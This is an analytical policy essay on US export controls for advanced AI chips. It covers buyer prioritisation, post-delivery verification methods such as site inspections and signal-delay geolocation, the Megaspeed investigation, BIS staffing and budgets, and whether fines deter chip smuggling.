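Suppose a supplier has 100 chips. Well-known American cloud companies have ordered 60, unknown American companies 30, and an established Japanese operator 40. Each chip sold to the unknown companies has a 30% chance of diversion, and the other buyers never divert theirs. If American buyers get priority, they take 90 chips, the Japanese operator gets ten, and the supplier should expect nine chips to be diverted. If low-risk buyers get priority, the well-known American companies get 60, the Japanese operator gets 40, and none are diverted. But the unknown American companies, some of which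 are probably honest start-ups, get nothing.

A right of first refusal for American buyers could have helped Hao Global, an American company that pleaded guilty to smuggling. A supplier that rejected its order might have had to explain to BIS why an American customer was still waiting. Any such law should let suppliers exclude from the backlog any orders they refuse because of diversion risk.

The table applies each approach to four invented buyers that each want 1,000 H200s.

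| Buyer | Country quotas (2025 rule) | January 2026 rule | American buyers first | Low-risk buyers first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown company in Florida | No quota | Sales to China must not delay its order | Near the front | Near the back |
| Established operator in Osaka | No quota | No protection | Behind American buyers | Near the front |
| New company in Bangkok with no data centre | Below the small-order limit, so no licence | No protection | Behind American buyers | At the back |
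| Tencent, for use in Shenzhen | BIS presumes it will refuse | BIS decides case by case | Only if no American buyer is waiting | Depends on whether Tencent would pass the chips on |

The last row shows a limit of ranking buyers by diversion risk. If BIS licenses Tencent to use H200s in Shenzhen and Tencent does so, no chips have been diverted. Tencent might even pose a fairly low diversion risk, because it wants the chips for itself. The government has to decide separately whether China should have the chips at all, before a supplier ranks buyers.

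Much of the conflict would disappear if governments and suppliers checked risk first and used nationality only to rank the buyers who passed. In the example, the well-known American companies would still get all 60 of their chips, and if supply fell to 80, the Japanese operator would bear the shortfall. The unknown American companies would have to wait until they could show who owned them and where the chips would run. Politicians may find that wait hard to defend to a start-up in their own state, particularly if the chips it wanted go to the Japanese operator instead.

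## Checking where chips are after delivery

Suppliers and governments choose buyers partly by predicting where the chips will end up. Checks after delivery can show whether those predictions were right. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume such checks are possible but don't provide the means to carry them out.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares checks that could be working within about a year. The checks differ mainly in cost and in how easily a dishonest buyer can fake the result.

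### Visiting the site

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the servers, read their serial numbers and see whether they are running. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where a less labour-intensive check has found something odd, because visits take a lot of staff time and travel. BIS or an outside auditor could carry out the inspections, and Nvidia already makes its own visits.

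The inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these show what a buyer has received over time, not what should be in a particular building today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres it has approved in advance. It could extend these requirements to every large buyer at little cost, since a company that pays about $300,000 for a server presumably keeps track of it anyway.

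Checking a random sample is usually enough to detect large-scale diversion:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 37% of a buyer's chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see ten chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 99% chance of naming at least one that the buyer can't produce. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. The sample has to come from a list of everything the buyer has received, because a sample taken from the racks in the room can't include missing chips.

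Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed. But advanced AI chips can also prove their identity using a secret key stored inside them, a process called attestation. An inspector can ask staff to switch on a few machines, then check that each chip responds using the right key.

A visit also shows only where the chips are that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes anonymous claims that smugglers built complete data centres in South-East Asia, passed an inspection, then dismantled the servers and took them to China in suitcases. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so the smugglers would have had to carry it in pieces. Nvidia's scepticism about the suitcases is understandable, but moving servers after an inspection is plausible. An unannounced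 second visit a few months later would be a good way to detect such a move.

### Checking by video

Video inspection is cheaper than in-person inspection because nobody has to travel. BIS or an auditor can watch the server rooms through fixed cameras, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. If a site can't install cameras, an employee can walk around with one while the auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective.

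The buyer controls the building and may be able to fake the video, since AI can generate a false live feed. Auditors can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, but this is probably a weaker defence than it used to be, because software that generates video in real time may be able to add the code. Cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key are harder to imitate. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by the other.

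Even genuine video shows only the places that have cameras. In the late 1980s the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because it relied too heavily on inspecting particular facilities. A camera at a buyer's main data centre could likewise show 5,000 servers running normally while another 3,000 sit in a warehouse in Shenzhen. Video is therefore most useful for repeat checks at a site that someone has already visited, used together with a list of all the chips the buyer owns.

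### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective. It wouldn't disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 136,000 chips would replace about 600 a year.

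A smuggler could still meet the deadline, because Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. They could remove the chip from a server in China, fly it to Malaysia and hand it to a courier there. This would be much harder with 300 chips than with ten, so requests for more chips at once would work better. BIS would also need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

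### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can help show where it is. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is random, and the signature shows which chip replied.

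Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre. A ten-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China, but it could come from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, or from a warehouse just across the border in Johor. Readings from several landmarks can narrow the area, but not to a single address.

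The method is harder to use close to China. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a reply would have to reach a landmark in Taipei within about 2.5 milliseconds to rule Fuzhou out.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay. Suppose a chip legitimately in Kuala Lumpur usually answers the Singapore landmark in eight milliseconds but sometimes takes 30. If the landmark accepts any reply within 30 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen can pass too. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond of allowance lets a smuggled chip be about 100 kilometres farther away, measured along the fibre.

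For routine checks, the landmark can largely avoid this problem by sending 100 requests and using the fastest reply. Congestion can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, so an honest operator needs only one fast reply to pass.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a stricter system that builds a 5G radio into the chip's package and suspends computing if the chip keeps failing the test. In their simulations, a fast type of 5G reduced the variation in reply times when no one is cheating from about 39 milliseconds to 2.6. This reduced the distance a chip could be moved without detection from about 3,900 kilometres to 260. The system would require new hardware, so it wouldn't help with chips already sold.

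Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre to make a distant chip appear closer. This would work if the verifier assumed ordinary internet speeds, but the 1,000-kilometre limit already allows for a perfectly direct fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so allowing for them would extend the limit to 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key or took control of a landmark could defeat the check entirely.

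But smugglers don't need to do any of this if nobody follows up when a chip fails to reply. A chip still in its box can't reply, and neither can a smuggled chip that someone in Shenzhen keeps off the network. The verifier therefore needs a list of chips that should be replying and a deadline for each one's first reply. Even then, the method can't cover a data centre with no outside connection, and it doesn't show who is renting the chips.

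Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the running cost is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, which is low enough that there is little reason to limit the method to risky buyers. The table compares the main options.

| Check | Who does it | Cost | What it misses | When to use it |
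| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | BIS, an auditor or the supplier | High | Undeclared sites and chips moved afterwards | Large or risky orders, and after a warning sign |
| Remote video | BIS or an auditor | Moderate | Faked video and anything off camera | Between visits |
| Request to return chips | BIS, with embassy staff | Moderate | Chips that a smuggler can bring back in time | Countries with a high risk of diversion |
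| Signal delay | The chip designer runs the landmarks; BIS can request checks | Low | Chips in boxes, exact addresses and remote users | Continuously, for all connected chips |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using signal delay to monitor all connected chips and following up on a missing or slow reply with a video check or a visit.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. The operator installs a program that reports on the state of each chip. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Researchers have already built a basic version of the delay method for the H100.

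Customers may decline to install Fleet Intelligence, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that those who do install it can later disable or remove it. A smuggler can easily avoid it, so it is more useful for confirming that honest buyers still have their chips than for catching smugglers.

Nvidia could make location checks more useful during a shortage by delivering earlier to buyers who agree to leave them running. If most cloud companies agreed, a refusal would be a reason to ask questions. Some buyers, such as a government that keeps its data centre off outside networks, would still have good reasons to refuse, and Nvidia could inspect their sites in person.

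### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips, using methods that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The signal-delay method would probably qualify, but the bill doesn't require it. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

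The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

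The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and compares the bill with the strict satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts.

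Researchers have demonstrated a basic location check and Nvidia is building one, so "infeasible" seems too strong. It is fair to call the method untested, since nobody has tried it on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it. The satellite comparison is a better argument against broad licensing than against a check that costs a few dollars per chip. Some foreign customers may still dislike telling an American company where their chips are.

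A rule that applies only to exports could miss some smugglers. If chipmakers installed the checks only on chips declared as exports, the chips that Hao Global bought as an American company might never have had them. Putting the same software on every chip would close this gap.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Nvidia and government inspectors have repeatedly checked Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but still haven't publicly accounted for all its chips. Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). It has rented computing power to Alibaba from many of its sites.

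Bloomberg's December 2025 figures show about 136,000 GPUs imported and 86,000 catalogued by Nvidia, which leaves 37% of the imports unaccounted for. The import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line, yet Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in the data centres. Nvidia said its staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there hadn't gone to China, but it wouldn't say whether that hardware made up the difference.

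The Commerce Department, which had been investigating since 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that month.

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee what happened before that decision. He said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the list. It was the first time Huang had publicly said Nvidia had concerns about Megaspeed, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

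This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in December 2025, six months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, that its visits had "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be". Nvidia also said it had identified "substantially" all the products, which is a weaker claim. Later visits may have resolved some of its doubts, but Nvidia could have shown this by publishing how many chips it had found in the warehouses. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying about having counted every chip.

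The no-sell decision may not have stopped every delivery either. According to the summary of Bloomberg's report, another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025. If so, a server maker that already had the chips may have supplied them, and Nvidia's decision alone wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

The missing GPUs may still have been in boxes. Huang testified that data centres often leave computers packed for weeks or months before setting them up. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's worldwide licence rule was due to take effect. An honest company might well have bought early to avoid the rule and then run out of room to install them. At eight GPUs per server, 50,000 GPUs fill 6,250 servers, which would need nearly 90 megawatts if they were all B200 machines.

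The two counts may also cover different dates, since the customs total runs to November 2025 and Nvidia may have made some of its counts earlier. Megaspeed could have had sites that Nvidia didn't visit, or lawfully sold some machines to other companies in the region. Customs records can also count a server twice if it leaves for repair and comes back.

These explanations were more convincing in the summer of 2025 than they are now. A company can reasonably leave new servers in boxes for three months, but after 18 months it should have installed them or be able to show where they are. Epoch AI values the 50,000 GPUs at about $1.7 billion, so leaving them in storage would be very expensive. Megaspeed could settle much of the question by letting inspectors choose serial numbers from the sellers' records and then showing them those chips.

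The Blackwell rack found in a Shanghai data centre tied to Alice Huang makes diversion more plausible. But its first buyer is still unknown, and a single rack can't account for 50,000 chips. Public evidence does not show how many of the missing GPUs reached China, if any did.

Finding all the chips wouldn't settle the questions about Megaspeed's ownership. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China, while Nvidia said the company had no Chinese shareholders. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, sales to it would have needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

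### Megaspeed's denial and the investigations

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, but Megaspeed has not said how many it owns.

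The Justice Department is leading the American criminal investigation and has not announced charges against Megaspeed. The department has sent subpoenas to Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators don't regard Nvidia as a target. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that it was still looking into the company and its affiliates.

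Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of local law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, sent hardware abroad, and Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that it did. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because Malaysia's trade minister has admitted that the government doesn't know who is importing the chips. Malaysia also didn't require permits to export them until July 2025, after most of Megaspeed's purchases.

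BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent Megaspeed money, is also on the list. Alibaba says that Apex's listing was a mistake and that Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

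Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips because BIS left out a designation that covers more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, at least about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. The listing also makes BIS much more likely to refuse a licence.

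The delay is harder to defend, because BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after its own inspection and Nvidia's decision not to sell to the company. The reporting duty in the Chip Security Act wouldn't have prevented the delay, since BIS already knew about the suspicions.

### Outside auditors

BIS doesn't have enough inspectors to visit every large data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. The auditors could inspect sites, carry out video checks and trace a random sample of chips through the shipping records. They could also check whether sellers had investigated their customers properly. BIS would keep the results and could use them when deciding whether to renew a licence.

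How far an audit can be trusted depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. A company that hires its own auditor can look for one that asks few questions, and prosecutors say an insider in the Super Micro case arranged a "friendly" audit. Megaspeed's census has a milder version of this problem. The law firm may count accurately, but Megaspeed is its client and can probably decide how much of the result to publish.

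BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from sellers, assigning auditors at random and repeating a few of their inspections. A fee of 0.1% on a $100 million order would raise $100,000, which should pay for a small team to visit a site. An auditor that approved a warehouse of dummy servers would risk losing its accreditation.

Auditors would still need permission to enter a foreign company's building. Suppliers can write inspection rights into their contracts and require resellers to pass them on to later buyers. Without those terms, an auditor has little more power to inspect chips than the Nvidia staff who couldn't open Megaspeed's boxes.

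### Using the results in the next allocation

A supplier can use each check to decide whether the buyer should receive more chips. The important figure is the share of all delivered chips that the buyer can account for, including those it bought through other sellers. According to the reported figures, Megaspeed could account for 86,000 of 136,000 chips, or 63%.

| Result of the check | What happens to the next order |
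| --- | --- |
| Chips running at the declared site | Ships in its normal turn |
| Chips in storage that the inspector has seen | Waits until most of them are running |
| Buyer refuses access to some chips | Goes on hold, and another buyer gets the supply |
| Chips missing without a good explanation | Supplier cancels it and tells BIS |

Suppose a supplier ships an order of 136,000 chips in batches of 10,000, and sends each new batch only when the buyer has accounted for 95% of the chips delivered so far. A buyer that diverts 37% of the first batch can account for only 6,300 chips, so it gets no more. It has diverted 3,700 chips, instead of the roughly 50,000 it would have diverted at the same rate from the full order. A careful smuggler could still divert just under 5% of each batch, or about 6,800 chips in total, but checking individual serial numbers would make even that difficult.

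Automatic checks need a more lenient rule because chips that are where they should be will sometimes fail. If the system tests 100,000 chips once a day and wrongly rejects one reply in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms daily. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 tests. A supplier could then ask for a video check before delaying an order.

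Axelrod (2023), then head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that a foreign government has 60 days to allow an inspection. After that, BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which covers companies whose reliability it couldn't confirm, and further delay can lead to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), another BIS official, explained that buyers on the Unverified List lose access to some licence exemptions and that sellers have to keep more records. A supplier should also hold new orders from these buyers, but it shouldn't treat them as proven smugglers, because their government may have caused the delay.

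Passing a check should help a buyer too. A new cloud company that can show 500 chips running has given the supplier better evidence than a business plan, and the supplier could reasonably supply it before a company that hasn't allowed a visit. But a smuggler could behave well with 500 chips to qualify for 50,000, so the supplier should keep checking as orders grow.

Data-centre owners can also move scarce resources to another customer. Bridge Data Centers ended its contract with Megaspeed at a Malaysian site and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of power to Zenplayer, another cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That is enough power for about 38,000 B200s, not counting cooling. But any chips already installed there would have to go somewhere else, and signal-delay checks don't work while chips are in transit. An owner that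 removes a suspected smuggler should tell BIS and the supplier first, so that someone can record the chips' serial numbers and check them again at their next address.

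## What selling to fewer buyers does to enforcement

If suppliers sold AI chips only to buyers they had checked, BIS would have fewer places to inspect and a better chance of finding any smuggler among those buyers. But smugglers could respond by buying through other channels or paying someone to get them approved. The benefit of a shorter list of buyers depends on how few inspectors BIS has and how easily a refused buyer can get the same chips elsewhere.

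### BIS's staff and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 11 export control officers abroad in February 2026, according to *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, a congresswoman's statement at a hearing on enforcement. These officers visit foreign buyers to check whether the buyers are using controlled goods as declared. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia. The agents who investigate violations also had heavy caseloads, averaging 26 cases and another 19 leads each, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

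BIS has grown more slowly than its workload. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Most of the recent money went to controls on Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

The Trump administration has asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Kessler told Congress that enforcement would get most of the increase (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table combines his figures with those from testimony by Peters, the head of BIS enforcement (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026), and from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

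| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole bureau | about $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

It's unclear why the reported number of officers rose from 11 to 25. The 2026 budget may have paid for new posts, but Kessler's figure could also include vacancies or staff who don't carry out inspections.

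Congress hasn't yet passed BIS's 2027 funding, though the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* supports the full $450 million. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a stopgap law keeps most federal spending near 2026 levels until 11 December, and that Congress may extend it into January. Once it had the money, BIS would still have to hire staff, and Matt Borman, a former senior official there, said it struggles to keep them because industry pays better, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*.

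Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that he put the return at three to ten times an agent's cost. Peters's figures for 2025 are near the bottom of that range, with $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution from an $87 million enforcement budget.

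The largest fines came from established companies that had the money to pay them. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, paid $252 million in a single settlement, while Hao Global had almost no assets. An agency that judged its agents by the fines they collected would steer them away from companies like Hao Global, so the smuggling that more agents could stop is a better argument for hiring them than the fines they could collect.

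### How many buyers BIS can visit

BIS's officers made more than 1,400 checks in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a proposal to station at least 30 officers abroad. With 11 officers, that is about 127 checks each. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If a tenth of them went to AI chip buyers, each officer would make about 13 such visits a year:

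share of sites visited = (officers × visits per officer) ÷ number of sites

The table applies this to an invented list of 1,000 sites, and to the same list after suppliers have dropped 600 of them.

| Officers | Visits to AI sites a year | Share of 1,000 sites | Share of 400 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 140 | 14% | 35% |
| 25 | 318 | 32% | 80% |
| 65 | 827 | 83% | All, about twice |

Eleven officers could visit each site on the longer list about once every seven years, by which time its chips will be obsolete. They could visit each site on the shorter list about once every three years. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, and an officer who visited each of them once in a year would have time for about ten other checks across Southeast Asia.

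A shorter list of buyers helps enforcement less if a few buyers take most of the chips. If ten companies buy 90% of a region's supply, 11 officers can visit all ten whether the full list has 40 names or 400. Cutting the list mainly helps BIS check the companies that buy the remaining 10%.

The calculation also leaves out companies that are no longer on the list but still get chips, and BIS may not know where to find them. Borman said the bureau has good records of what leaves the United States but much poorer data on goods leaving other countries, where most AI servers change hands. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would have too few resources even with the full $450 million, and that the most practical checks are those that private companies carry out alongside the bureau.

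### What a seller has to know

BIS can fine a company that ships chips without a required licence even if the company didn't realise it needed one. But many sellers in diversion cases made a sale that was lawful on paper, such as a shipment to Malaysia before November 2026. BIS can usually penalise such a seller only if it had "knowledge", which includes being aware of a high probability that the chips would go on to China. For a criminal conviction, which carries up to 20 years in prison, prosecutors have to prove that the person acted "wilfully", which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

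When chips pass through many hands, every seller may be able to meet this standard while a large share of the chips still leak. Suppose a server goes through four sales before it reaches an operator, and at each sale there is a 10% chance that the buyer will divert it:

chance of diversion = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

None of the four sellers thinks its own customer is likely to break the law, and each may be right, yet about a third of the servers end up in China. If the server maker sells directly to the operator, the chance that a server ends up there falls to 10%. Just as importantly, BIS then has only one seller to question, and that seller can't say that checking the operator was a distributor's job.

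The November 2026 rule tightens the standard for sales to data centres, because BIS presumes knowledge if the operator won't say how it checks its customers. Sales inside the United States are harder to police. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion article by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that export law aims to stop chips leaving the country and doesn't prevent Chinese companies from buying them inside it. Burnham wants Congress to make sellers examine customers more closely before the sale. That would have helped against Hao Global, whose supplier could treat it as an ordinary American customer.

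Sellers also face other legal risks. About a week after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, investors sued the company, alleging that it had hidden its dependence on illegal sales, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). BIS also wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. The extension could matter a lot for AI chips, since investigators often reconstruct a scheme years after the servers are gone.

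### Whether fines deter smuggling

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For sales above about $187,000, which include nearly every AI server, the maximum is twice the value. Peters told Congress that this maximum isn't enough to deter violators. He suggested that fines might start at four times the value, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*.

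average fine = chance of detection × fine as a multiple of the sale

At a 25% chance of detection, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled computing power, a fine of four times the sale's value would cost the violator the full value of the sale on average. Today's maximum fine would cost half the value on average. Whether either fine is enough to deter a violator depends on the profit from the sale. The sale stops being profitable on average when the chance of detection reaches the profit divided by the fine.

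Smuggling can be very profitable. An eight-chip B300 server fetched around $1 million in China in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the price reached $2.8 million later that year, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The article calls the product a rack, but the price suggests a single server.

| Violator | Profit as a share of the sale | Detection needed at twice the value | Detection needed at four times |
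| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server maker with a 10% margin | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Smuggler who buys at $600,000 and sells at $1 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Smuggler who buys at $600,000 and sells at $2.8 million | 79% | 39% | 20% |

At 25% detection, today's maximum fine should be just enough to deter the smuggler who sells at $1 million, but not the one who sells at $2.8 million. A fine of four times the value should deter both. This assumes that BIS bases the fine on the price in China. If BIS has only the export papers and uses the $600,000 price listed there, a fourfold fine costs the smuggler $600,000 on average, against a profit of $2.2 million on the $2.8 million sale.

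The 25% figure also overstates how often violators pay fines, because it measures the share of diverted computing power that is detected. If only one detected violator in five paid in full, the effective rate would be 5%, and a fine of four times the sale price would cost violators an average of 20% of that price. Because a shell company can leave a fine unpaid, the people behind it have more reason to fear prison.

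Higher fines would therefore fall mostly on server makers and distributors that can afford to pay them. For them the present maximum already looks large enough, since a company with a 10% margin would lose money if it paid the maximum in more than one case out of 20. BIS's main difficulty with these companies is proving what they knew. Peters has complained that companies treat penalties as "a mere cost of doing business", but also cautioned that very high fines could discourage them from reporting their own violations. The Justice Department tries to encourage reporting with a presumption that it won't prosecute a company that comes forward, cooperates fully and fixes the problem.

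### Where refused buyers go

A buyer that Nvidia refuses can try a small reseller that orders a few servers at a time. It can also set up an American front company, which Nvidia's Asian white list wouldn't cover, or buy used chips from an earlier customer. These routes weaken the policy even if they replace only part of the lost supply. If a white list blocks 1,000 chips from reaching China but smugglers obtain 600 replacements through resellers, the list has prevented 400 diversions and probably made the other 600 more expensive.

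The best evidence of displacement since mid-2026 is about companies renting computing power. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the white list encouraged more Chinese companies to lease it abroad rather than smuggle chips or use other options. Some of this demand has moved to Europe. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips there after the White House said the company had used such chips in Thailand. The November rule has since restricted this kind of remote access, so the pressure to smuggle may be greater in 2027 than in 2026.

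The Chinese price of a B300 server nearly tripled, which suggests a shortage of smuggled servers. The price should not have risen that much if smugglers had easily replaced their old suppliers with small resellers. But growing demand could explain some of the increase, and the $2.8 million figure may come from an unusual sale.

Malaysian customs found evidence that smuggling continued. On 15 October, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12.1 million, declared as electronic components. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that officials linked them to a suspected syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. At eight chips per server, the two seizures total 816 chips. Customs hasn't said who first bought the October servers, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from an approved buyer or a reseller.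 The June seizure came before news of the white list, so the syndicate was not simply a response to it.

Small resellers do advertise restricted chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that offer them to Russian customers. In October 2026, one of these companies, Foshan Runli Technology, advertised 80 B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia. WireScreen couldn't confirm that any of Runli's shipments contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. WireScreen counted dozens of Runli's advertisements going back to November 2025, well before the white list, so they're poor evidence that the list created this trade.

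Resale by existing owners is a newer concern. After BIS announced the November rule, sellers began offering thousands of B300 chips that data centres had bought to rent to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Many of the first buyers would have passed whatever checks Nvidia and the server makers applied. The next buyers may face no such checks, although moving the chips within or out of Malaysia can still require a BIS licence. Operators say they are looking for American customers, and there is no public evidence that any of this batch has gone to China. But a vendor in Shenzhen told a reporter that he also sells to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan (2026), *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

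There is no comparable evidence of a move towards American front companies. The known cases, including Earthmade, began before the white list. C4ADS's procurement records end in January 2026, so a similar study of the second half of 2026 could help show whether this has changed.

### Approval as something to buy

At a profit of $2.2 million a server, a smuggler approved to buy 500 servers could make $1.1 billion. A $1 million bribe to the employee who approves buyers would cost less than a thousandth of that. The Taiwanese indictment alleges a smaller version of this problem, in which an Nvidia manager helped Flying Tiger pass an inspection.

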